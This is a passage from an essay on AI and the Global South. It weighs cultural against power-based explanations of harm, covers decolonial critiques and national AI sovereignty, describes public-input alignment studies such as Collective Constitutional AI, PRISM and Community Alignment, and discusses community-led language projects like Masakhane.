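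For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, journalism and education. With some exceptions, those in the Global South used the models for more ambitious tasks and were more positive about them than those in Europe, North America and Oceania. Journalists in South Africa used the models to write routine match reports so that they had more time for features. A teacher in Mexico had students ask ChatGPT maths and physics questions and then check its answers. An AI tutor in the United Arab Emirates translated lessons between Arabic and English and turned them into audio for students with disabilities.

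All of these users seem to have found the tool useful without needing a different theory of the person. Their experiences count against the claim that AI with Western origins must harm people elsewhere. But we can't tell from the interviews how typical these experiences are, because the interviewees were professionals and experts rather than a random sample of the people affected. Some of the best examples also come from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are far richer than most of the Global South.

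Young people in poorer countries have high hopes for AI too. The charity Restless Development, with academics from Makerere and Cambridge universities, surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in low- and middle-income countries. Nearly 80 per cent expected AI to improve education and learning (Stuff, 2026). Whether schools can meet those expectations will depend partly on equipment. Popken and Raman heard of Mexican schools with only one computer.

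Popken and Raman also found that the most valuable uses could be the riskiest, because language models often fill gaps where there are too few lawyers, teachers or journalists. In Singapore's small claims tribunals, where no lawyers take part, a chatbot gives people free legal information. If it is wrong, the claimant has no lawyer to catch the mistake. Yet none of the AI companies they spoke to said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once.

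## Is the divide about culture or about power?

Power seems to explain more of the divide than culture does, though the two are hard to separate. The cultural explanation is that AI serves some societies badly because its concepts are foreign to them. The power explanation is that a few firms and states decide what to build, and they would neglect the same people even if everyone shared the same values. Strong evidence shows that a few firms and states make these decisions, but researchers have to work out case by case whether that control caused a particular failure.

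| Situation | Prediction if culture is the main cause | Prediction if power is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A poor country whose people share the developers' values | AI suits them | AI still neglects their needs |
| A rich country whose people have different values | AI suits them badly | Developers adapt it for customers who can pay |
| A disadvantaged minority in the developers' own country | AI suits them badly only if their values differ | AI serves them badly whatever their values |
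| A country that builds its own AI | AI improves only if the builders change the concepts | AI improves once the builders answer to local people |

The American healthcare algorithm that passed over Black patients is a test of the prediction about minorities. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) explain in *Decolonial AI* that the algorithm relied on how much a patient's care had cost, and that large American health systems put savings ahead of equity when they chose such tools. The pooled psychological studies found African Americans about as individualist as European Americans, so a foreign idea of the self is an unlikely cause. The harm came from the buyers' preference for savings and from a health system that had long spent less on Black patients.

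### Who writes the principles and who builds the systems

A 2020 study found that 58 per cent of 214 AI ethics and governance initiatives began in Europe and North America. *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* (Roche, Wall and Lewis, 2022) searched 463 AI policy documents, from a list kept by the Council of Europe, for terms such as "developing countries", "Africa", "India" and "sustainable". A third contained none of the terms, and only about 5 per cent used "Global South" or a related phrase such as "global poverty". The United States, Britain and Germany produced 32 per cent of the documents, and the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations another 27 per cent.

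A European organisation compiled the list, so it may overstate Europe's share. Counting words is also crude, because a ministry can mention Africa without consulting any Africans. But a more recent review of 200 guidelines, which Roche and colleagues cite, found a similar imbalance. Most came from Europe, North America and Asia, while regions such as South America, Africa and Oceania supplied less than 5 per cent.

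That review covered more of the world than earlier ones, yet it found nearly the same favourite principles: transparency, reliability, accountability, privacy and fairness. This is evidence against the cultural explanation, under which different places should favour different principles. It isn't decisive, because so few of the documents came from the poorest regions, and governments there may copy what richer ones have written. Yilma's finding that five African strategies left out Ubuntu is also ambiguous, because the officials may have found the international principles acceptable or may have wanted to reassure investors.

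Control over the technology itself is even more concentrated. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), the essay cites estimates that the United States received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10 per cent, and all other countries together 18 per cent. The essay also cites a study of over 10,000 people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a major event in AI research, in which three-quarters worked for American or Chinese employers. Because the study groups people by employer, an engineer from Hyderabad who works for Google counts as American, so the figure is better evidence about who holds power than about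 whose culture shapes the work.

Anthony and colleagues describe the result as a divide between producers and consumers of AI. Producers decide what a system should optimise, when it is ready to sell and which mistakes matter most. In one of their examples, the developer of a program that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis must choose between missing more cases and raising more false alarms.

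Suppose 10,000 people are screened, of whom 100 have the disease:

| Setting | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Patients needing a follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about false alarms | 80 | 20 | 200 | 280 |
| Cautious about missed cases | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,095 |

A hospital in Boston would probably choose the setting that misses five cases. A rural district whose only laboratory can run 300 tests might do better with the other setting, because a thousand false alarms would keep many sick people from being tested. Doctors in both places could have the same values, but if the developer sells only the setting that suits Boston, the district suffers because it had no part in the decision.

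The way companies are organised makes such mistakes harder to correct. Anthony and colleagues report that multinationals often keep their policy and responsible AI teams at headquarters, usually in the United States, while regional offices handle sales and operations. Someone in the Global South who complains about an algorithm may reach an employee who has no authority over it. A foreign assumption can explain the original mistake, as with phones designed for a single user, but the company's structure and incentives help explain why it isn't fixed.

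### Decolonial AI

Mohamed and colleagues give the best-known account of how this concentration of power arose. They use the term "coloniality" for the patterns of power that survived the end of colonial rule, including control over labour, institutions and what counts as knowledge. They also borrow the distinction between a metropole, the centre that sets the rules, and a periphery that must accept them. The metropole can be a technology company as well as a state.

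"Decolonial AI" (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) finds coloniality in five places: automated decisions, low-paid data labelling, tests of unfinished systems, AI policy, and development projects. As an example of testing, it says the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica developed its tools during Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. The paper calls this "ethics dumping", meaning that an organisation exports research it could not carry out at home.

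As remedies, they propose that developers keep asking whose interests a system serves while building it, rather than leave the question to a final review. They also want people at the centre to learn from those at the periphery, and communities to have the political power to shape the technology they use.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) extends the argument to the supply chain, from African mines to data centres. It cites the Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could filter it out of ChatGPT. The workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Their employer, Sama, said it had lifted 50,000 people out of poverty. This case fits the power explanation, because objecting to reading accounts of child abuse for nine hours a day on that wage doesn't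 require a relational theory of the self.

Decolonial writers would mostly refuse to choose between culture and power, because they think each supports the other. Muldoon and Wu argue that Europeans used claims to universal knowledge to justify taking land and labour, and that AI companies inherit those claims. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) likewise blames both Western universalism and digital capitalism. According to *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), a powerful company behaves as a metropole when it treats its own ethics as universally correct and marginalises every other view. In this last account, the company's power matters as well as its convictions, because a small firm with the same convictions could not impose them on anybody.

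Sabelo Mhlambi criticises Western rationality on cultural grounds, but he gives colonisation an economic cause. In Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), he says it was "a financial decision" and that racism arose later to justify the greed. If the same is true of AI, persuading engineers to adopt Ubuntu would do little while their employers could still profit from ignoring it.

### Objections to the decolonial argument

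Some of the examples are weaker than they look. Cambridge Analytica had already worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign by the time Kenya voted in August 2017, so the Kenyan election could not have been a rehearsal for it. Mohamed and colleagues point out that many data labellers live in former colonies. But Muldoon and Wu note that many also live in the United States, and companies may choose India or the Philippines for low wages and good English. Colonial history helped to produce both the wages and the English. This makes the theory plausible but hard to test, because almost any inequality between countries has some colonial history behind it.

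Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn that talk of metropoles and peripheries can reduce people's lives to "the West and the rest". They list two national identity schemes, India's Aadhaar and Kenya's Huduma Namba, among the systems that raise human rights concerns. In both cases, it is citizens' own government that has power over them. *Decolonial critique in AI policy-making and policy analysis* therefore proposes a more critical account of the state.

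In *Relativism, Universalism and the Limits of the Pluriversal Model of Decolonization*, the philosopher Olanipekun (2025) questions an ideal that many decolonial writers share, a "pluriverse" in which many ways of knowing coexist. He is writing about African universities rather than AI, but Mohamed and colleagues appeal to the same ideal. On one version, a practice is legitimate only if it leaves room for other worlds. Olanipekun asks whether this standard applies to everyone. If it does, it is the kind of universal rule its supporters distrust. Otherwise, a company that rejects the standard has done nothing wrong by its own standards. I think decolonial writers should accept that some of their principles are universal, since their objection to exploitation is hard to understand otherwise.

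Muldoon and Wu report that Mumford objects from the opposite side, saying theories of "data colonialism" concentrate on the extraction of data and neglect Europe's false claim to universal knowledge. This disagreement affects the remedy, because better wages, taxes and data laws could satisfy someone who objects mainly to extraction, but Mumford's concern would remain even if every worker were well paid.

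### A state's autonomy and a person's

Writers on AI governance also apply the word "autonomy" to countries. A state's autonomy is its government's ability to make and enforce its own policies without a foreign government or company blocking them. A person's autonomy depends on whether she can think about her choices and recognise them as her own. A state has no single mind to do this, and it acts through officials, who may not represent the people they govern.

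Dependence on foreign technology can limit a state in several ways. Anthony and colleagues describe governments that hesitate to protect the public from a technology company because they need its investment. A supplier's contracts may also give it a country's data and be expensive to leave. In *Data was never free*, the African policy institute ACTS objects to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data that technology companies store abroad.

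More autonomy for the state can mean less for its citizens. A government with its own data centres and language model could use them to watch its opponents, and a woman in that country might speak more freely to a foreign chatbot. But a weak state can leave people unprotected. The borrowers in southern India whom lenders harassed needed a regulator that was able and willing to act. So "digital sovereignty", the usual name for a state's control over its technology, will not necessarily give people more control over their lives.

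### New suppliers and a sudden withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). They were not available again until 1 July. A clinic in Nairobi or a bank in Frankfurt that relied on one of them would have lost it, whatever its staff believed about the self. This dependence supports the power explanation of who gets access to AI, but that explanation can't account for why a model gives individualist advice about marriage.

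Open-weight models are one protection against such decisions. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with powerful enough computers can keep running it and alter it. The strongest now come from China and are some months behind the best American models. An article in South Africa's Mail & Guardian welcomes them as an answer to reliance on closed models from a single country. Dhanani (2026) finds in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that countries in the Global South have more choice as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* argues that governments can use the rivalry to get better terms.

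If power is the main cause, this kind of competition should improve how AI serves poorer countries even when the models' values stay the same. Haslett and colleagues' comparison suggests that Chinese and American models have similar values. It is less clear whether the service has improved, and the new suppliers have their own interests. The Atlantic Council reports that Chinese firms have financed surveillance cameras as well as fibre-optic cables, and that China promotes its own approach to AI governance at the United Nations.

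A country that uses an open model still needs chips to run it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in AI data centres. A government that runs a Chinese model will therefore often run it on American-designed hardware, which the United States can refuse to sell.

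Other countries are building models of their own. By 2024, according to Anthony and colleagues, developers in India had produced at least six large language models for the country's languages. In Southeast Asia, SEA-LION covered eleven languages and SeaLLM ten. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) says that Brazil, Mexico, India and South Africa want models trained on local languages and legal systems so that they do not have to depend on either Silicon Valley or Shenzhen. (African researchers have also organised their own language projects, such as Masakhane.)

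These projects mostly address missing languages and foreign control, which suggests that their builders see those as the urgent problems. Few of them set out to replace the idea of a rational agent or an autonomous user. Their independence also has limits. Developers at the Chinese company Alibaba built the first version of SeaLLM on Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta. A country can get a model that works well in its language and still have little influence over the values it was trained to reflect.

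### What the new seats can decide

Governments in the Global South could refuse international rules before they had much say in writing them. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows at the G20 summit, but refusing did not get them a declaration they preferred. Mohamed and colleagues say the Osaka Track did not represent the three countries' interests.

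Global Majority countries have since gained more formal representation in AI governance. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve as individual experts rather than delegates. No more than two may have the same nationality, so Americans and Chinese can together hold at most four seats. The panel assesses evidence about AI's risks and benefits but may not prescribe policy. The Assembly also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can use it to compare policies and look for agreement, but it cannot bind them.

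The African Union's 2024 strategy gives its 55 members a shared position to take into international meetings on AI, but each government still has to pass and enforce its own laws. In February 2026, India hosted the first global AI summit held in the Global South. Shortly beforehand, *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) called the summit a chance to test and formalise new kinds of cooperation between Southern countries. Commitments made at these summits are voluntary, so governments and companies can abandon them without penalty.

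Representation on international bodies could still matter. A panel with members from many countries may study harms that companies have no reason to look for, and a government can cite its findings when it negotiates with a supplier. But such bodies cannot make a company change a model, share its computing power or keep a service running. In June 2026 a single department of the American government could take two models off the market, and no international body had the authority to reverse that.

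## How have developers tried to let more people shape model behaviour?

Since 2023, AI developers and their partners have asked thousands of people in dozens of countries how language models should behave. The answers show that people want different things from the same model and that the usual training methods hide these differences. But the answers have had limited effect on the models people use, and the best-documented change to a released model is a single principle about disability. Developers usually choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

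### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, replaces some human ratings with written principles. A model compares two answers using a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and the developer trains on its choices. Because anyone can read the principles, the public could in theory write them. Huang, Liao and colleagues tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They worked at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that wants the public to have more say over AI.

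The researchers recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region but not on race. They turned away people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants added 1,127 more, but 275 statements were left after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve. One rejected proposal was that the AI should report illegal activity.

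Polis sorted the participants into two groups based on how they voted, one almost twice as large as the other. The researchers then gave each statement a "group-aware consensus" score by multiplying the proportion of one group that agreed with it by the proportion of the other that did. The invented example below assumes that the larger group contains 65 per cent of participants.

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score |
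|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 |
| Statement Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at about 0.72. Statement Y would pass that cut-off but statement X would not, although more people support X.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula limits this by letting either group block a statement, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. Twenty people who share a religious objection but are scattered across both groups could block almost nothing. The cut-off also excludes any question on which the groups clearly disagree, which may well include whether a daughter should put her parents first.

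Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well at language and maths. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained the evidence that the landing was real, whereas the other refused to answer.

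It also matched the opinions of every American political group less closely, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this was because it declined to give opinions more often. A model can therefore follow rules that the public helped write and still reflect the public's opinions less closely. The public's influence on training was also limited, because both models learned to be helpful from the same existing human ratings.

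*The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Anthropic added one principle from the public process to Claude 3's constitution. Under that principle, the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the constitution's other principles were the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023.

### PRISM and the question of who does the rating

Huang and colleagues asked people for general rules, whereas Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people to judge real conversations with AI models and recorded who gave each rating. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. Each then held up to six conversations, some about their values or something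 controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

Since each rating was linked to a person, the researchers could test how much the choice of raters matters. They repeatedly drew small groups from the American participants, found each group's favourite model and measured how well it suited other people. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that served the whole American sample worse than those picked by mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people picked models that did better for the sample as a whole but worse for people who were not white, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups.

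No model suited most people. The most popular one among Americans had a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Rankings also varied by region. One model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, although rankings based on small groups are unreliable.

People also disagreed about whether a model should share their values. On average, they rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100. Alignment with their own values averaged 54, and individual ratings varied widely. A model that reflects their culture is therefore not a priority for some users.

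The sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Everyone in it spoke English and used a website for paid research, which ruled out, for example, a health worker in Uttar Pradesh who speaks only Hindi. The researchers asked the models to limit their answers to about 50 words, which left little room for more than one point of view. Kirk and colleagues call this participation "thin", because the people whose feedback makes the training possible do not usually share in the profits.

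### When all the answers are alike

Ratings reveal a preference only if the answers being rated differ in the relevant way. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." A religious rater might want a reply that mentions the comfort of faith. If all four replies are secular, the rater still has to choose one, and the developer doesn't learn that the rater wanted a religious reply.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Meta, measured how common this problem is. It surveyed 15,000 people, in samples representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in a local language and chose the best of four replies to each. The researchers had prepared three of the replies to differ in values, mostly along the two axes of the World Values Survey's map. One axis runs from traditional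 and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

In all five countries, people's preferences varied widely around a balanced middle. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all their replies in English were on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41 per cent of people had preferences within the range the models covered. That figure is approximate, because the researchers scored people by their choices among prepared replies but used an AI judge to score the models. Still, it fits the evidence that models lean towards individual choice, and shows that this lean leaves out many Americans as well as many Indians. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and security-minded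 replies in Hindi.

When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for four replies that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60 per cent. They then tried to train models towards each end of the two axes. Training on ordinary sets of replies, including PRISM's, which came from 21 different models, barely changed the models' behaviour. After training on the more varied sets, the models beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The same AI judge chose the training answers and marked the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn such preferences from varied data, but not that people would like the resulting models.

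A company could hire raters in fifty countries and still learn little about their values if it showed them all the same four secular replies.

Zhang and colleagues used the varied method to build Community Alignment, which they describe as the largest open multilingual dataset of preferences. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, with two-thirds in languages other than English. The researchers paid participants between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so other researchers can see where raters disagreed about the same answers. The dataset is free to use, but it changes a product only if a developer trains on it. It covers no African country and only two countries in the Global South.

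### Three alternatives to one pooled score

A developer who has recorded these disagreements also needs a training method that preserves them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three kinds of model that could do this:

- An "Overton" model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
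- A steerable model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
- A distributional model gives different answers in the same proportions as some population would.

The earlier example of the young woman choosing between a job in the capital and her parents' shop shows how they differ. Of 100 raters, 69 thought a chatbot should tell her to decide for herself, and 31 thought it should tell her to decide with her parents.

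| Type of model | What she would read |
|---|---|
| One pooled score | Almost always, that it is her life and she should choose |
| Overton | The case for each view, and perhaps a compromise such as taking the job for a year |
| Steerable, set to put family first | That she should talk to her parents and look for a decision they can all accept |
| Distributional | "Decide for yourself" with a probability of 69 per cent, "decide together" with a probability of 31 per cent |

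The Overton answer would probably help her most if she is undecided. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that today's models already give such answers to some extent, since their longer answers typically include a few perspectives. An earlier system produced them by having one model summarise the views of several others, each trained to represent a community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to produce them by itself. But somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable, and "She should obey her father" might count as reasonable in one town but not in another.

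A steerable model works well if the user chooses the perspective. Developers often want to steer by culture instead, by telling the model to answer as someone from a given country would. This is risky because people in the same country wanted very different answers in Zhang and colleagues' survey. An instruction to answer "as an Indian" would therefore give many Indians advice they don't want.

Naming a nationality could also produce a stereotype, which may be why Won and Hu's models recommended confrontation more often when playing native speakers. Telling the model something about the person, such as "my parents' opinion matters a lot to me", would be safer.

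Distributional models are useful for predicting how a population would answer a survey, but less useful for giving advice, because two sisters could ask the same question and get opposite answers by chance. The developer would also have to choose which population to model, and the odds of each answer might be very different for the woman's village, her country and the chatbot's users worldwide.

A product could combine the first two approaches by setting out both views, asking the woman what matters to her and following her answer. But she would still have the final say over how much her parents' wishes count, which a follower of Ruiping Fan's Confucian account would not accept.

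### Global Dialogues

To consult people in many more countries, the Collective Intelligence Project also launched Global Dialogues in 2025. It surveys about 1,000 people in more than 70 countries every two months. Banks (2025) describes the process in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, written for Prolific, which recruits the participants. Each region's share of the sample matches its share of the world's population. The organisers translate the questions into seven languages. During a half-hour online session, participants write answers and vote on other people's, while software translates the answers and ranks them by how much agreement they attract.

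Matching each region's share does not make the participants typical of their region. Where Prolific had few members, it filled places first come, first served from any country in the region. Those places would tend to go to people who have a good internet connection and check the site often. People who are offline, who cannot read, or who speak none of the seven languages cannot join, and they are more common in poorer countries.

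The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people. Fifty-five per cent trusted AI chatbots, but about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. Two-thirds used AI for emotional support at least once a month, and 87 per cent feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it.

The Collective Intelligence Project's figures are inconsistent, however. Its annual review, *Democracy and AI*, counts six rounds and more than 10,000 people, although six rounds of 1,000 would make 6,000. The review also says that 58 per cent thought AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. In the other report, 58 per cent is the share who trusted chatbots more than elected representatives, and only 37 per cent thought AI would make better decisions than their government representatives. The review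 may attach the 58 per cent figure to the wrong question, so these numbers need checking against the published data before anyone relies on them.

Companies, governments and charities can submit their own questions, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. This makes the answers more likely to be used, but it also lets the people who build and regulate AI decide what to ask. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) drew on a pilot in six countries and a review of 44 papers. It found that public surveys about AI are prone to Western assumptions, including in how they present ethical ideas. For example, a survey that asks whether AI should respect "your decisions" assumes that the decisions belong to one person.

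The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes were among those that used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It also says that its own evaluations influenced how developers tuned their models in 2025, but it does not identify any specific change in its review. In India, it worked with Microsoft Research and the Indian organisation Karya to test models on more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, and it hopes the results will help officials decide which models are safe for public services. This work may have more influence on developers, because they can ignore a survey more easily than a large customer.

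### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has gone furthest in linking public input to its current rules. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive requests. They could explain their rankings in their own language but had to be able to read English. GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the agreement may have come from GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the rules.

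Researchers and a model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules, and OpenAI's staff reviewed these proposals. The company adopted some for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It was less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, or give them a vote on the result.

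A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked at people's reasons. It published about 15,000 criteria that participants in the same study had written or rated for judging answers to 986 requests, along with a short list of up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short list includes neither preference but requires the answer to discuss gender equality. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that the short lists often favour the dominant views among the participants.

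They then tested the criteria on 982 people, who ranked new answers to some of the requests. The answer that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the group's average ranking about 75 per cent of the time. The criteria therefore predict a group's preferences better than an individual's, a weakness they share with other pooled scores. OpenAI released the criteria as a tool for studying disagreement and measuring models, and did not announce plans to train a product on them.

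In March 2026, OpenAI said it was investing in more public feedback of this kind. It also wrote on its alignment blog that deciding which values AI should have "requires societal deliberation and collective input". So far, its own staff have made the final decisions.

Anthropic relied more on specialists for the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal critique, objects that a team in San Francisco chose Claude's values although people in dozens of countries use it. It adds that such a thorough document can make open questions look settled. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) imagined that official democratic processes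 might one day review such documents. Carlsmith helped write the constitution but was speaking in a personal capacity.

Anthropic has also consulted its users. In March 2026 it published a study in which nearly 81,000 people described how they used AI and what they hoped for and feared from it. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses such research to change Claude's behaviour. The study was far larger than the other consultations, but Anthropic invited only people who already used Claude, so it left out people who had never had access to the model, and relatives and neighbours who were affected by its advice but did not use it themselves.

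## What does AI design led by affected communities look like?

Communities in Africa and New Zealand have led the design of working translation and speech tools. Their control mainly affects which tools get built, who may use the data and when a tool is good enough to release. The tools use standard machine learning. One large project aims to replace the usual idea of an intelligent agent, but so far it has published mostly plans. The more ambitious procedures for community-led design are also largely untested.

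### From consultation to ownership

In participatory design, the people affected by a system help decide what is built and how. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted a say over the computers employers were bringing into workplaces. The term now covers projects that give people very different amounts of power. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes a range from crowdsourcing, where people only supply data, to "extreme citizen science", where they also define the problem and interpret the results.

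Communities have little control in the surveys and rating exercises that AI companies run. Where communities have the most control, they can choose the problem, keep the data and refuse to release a system they dislike.

### Masakhane

Masakhane is a network of researchers working on African languages, and its name roughly means "We build together" in isiZulu. Its founding paper, *Masakhane* (2020), traces the network to a 2019 meeting of the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at five major language technology conferences were with African institutions. Masakhane therefore required no qualifications to join. Someone who joined to get teaching materials in their own language could, with tutorials and a mentor, end up training a translation model. Members voted on meeting agendas, and within a year the network had more than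 400 members from at least 20 countries.

Members also chose which languages to work on, each picking the ones they valued most. Thirty-three volunteers contributed 46 translation models with test scores, mostly from English into African languages. Sixteen of the languages they translated into were classed as "Left-behind", meaning they have almost no digital data.

Nekoto and colleagues then tested some of the models on material other than the religious texts that had supplied most of their training data. They used the models to translate a COVID-19 survey of 39 questions and statements, and speakers of each language corrected the translations. The BLEU scores below measure how closely the machine's wording matches a correct translation, with 100 as a perfect match.

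| Translation from English into | Religious text | COVID-19 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Fon | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Shona | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 |

The survey scores should be on the high side, because a corrected translation keeps whatever the machine got right. Even so, the score for Dendi means that the evaluator rewrote nearly everything. The figures are rough, since most languages had only one or two evaluators, and two people who corrected the same Hausa translations agreed only modestly. But the Dendi speaker's corrections showed that the model wasn't usable, which a developer who relied on the religious text would have missed.

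Large commercial models have since learned many African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested several models, including the now dated Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, on 14 of these languages. On average, all of the models did better in English than in the African languages, although Gemini could identify the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic as in English.

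Masakhane's early members controlled the research but not the data. Most of the data came from JW300, a collection of translations published by the Jehovah's Witnesses. According to a legal case study, also called *Masakhane*, a 2023 audit by a centre in Nairobi found that the group's website prohibited this kind of use. Masakhane asked for permission, was refused, and had to abandon the dataset. Its members turned to data that African communities had made.

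They then had to decide whether to give that data away. The network's funding arm, the Masakhane African Languages Hub, has required grant holders to make all their data, models and code freely available, as Prime Progress' *African languages study grants now open* reports. Free data helps Google more than it helps a student in Kampala, because Google has the computers to exploit it. One team collected more than 5,000 sentences in a Namibian language but never released them, because it couldn't find a licence that would benefit the people who had made them.

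In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) propose a licence for such cases. Researchers and African companies use the data for free, while other companies pay a fee that must fund more data in the same language. They tried the licence on recordings of eight isiXhosa speakers reading from a government magazine. They have not yet shown that a dataset can finance its own growth this way, but they forecast that fees could expand one from 10 hours to 893 within a year. The forecast starts with monthly income equal to 1 per cent of the dataset's original cost and assumes growth of 20 per cent a quarter. At a constant cost per hour, that income would pay for fewer than two extra hours, so the forecast must depend on much larger sales.

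Special licences can also make datasets harder to combine. van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, audited more than twenty families of African-language data and points out that even two common Creative Commons licences can't be combined in one published dataset. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, was released under an ordinary open licence, although its creators acknowledge that such licences can undermine community ownership.

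Masakhane lists Ubuntu among its values and says this means "relationality, over individualism". This is clearest in how members share credit. The founding paper's first author is the symbol ∀, which means "for all" in logic and represents the whole community, and the other names follow in random order. Ubuntu changed how the community organised itself but not how its translation models learned, which was the same as for any others.

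### Te Hiku Media

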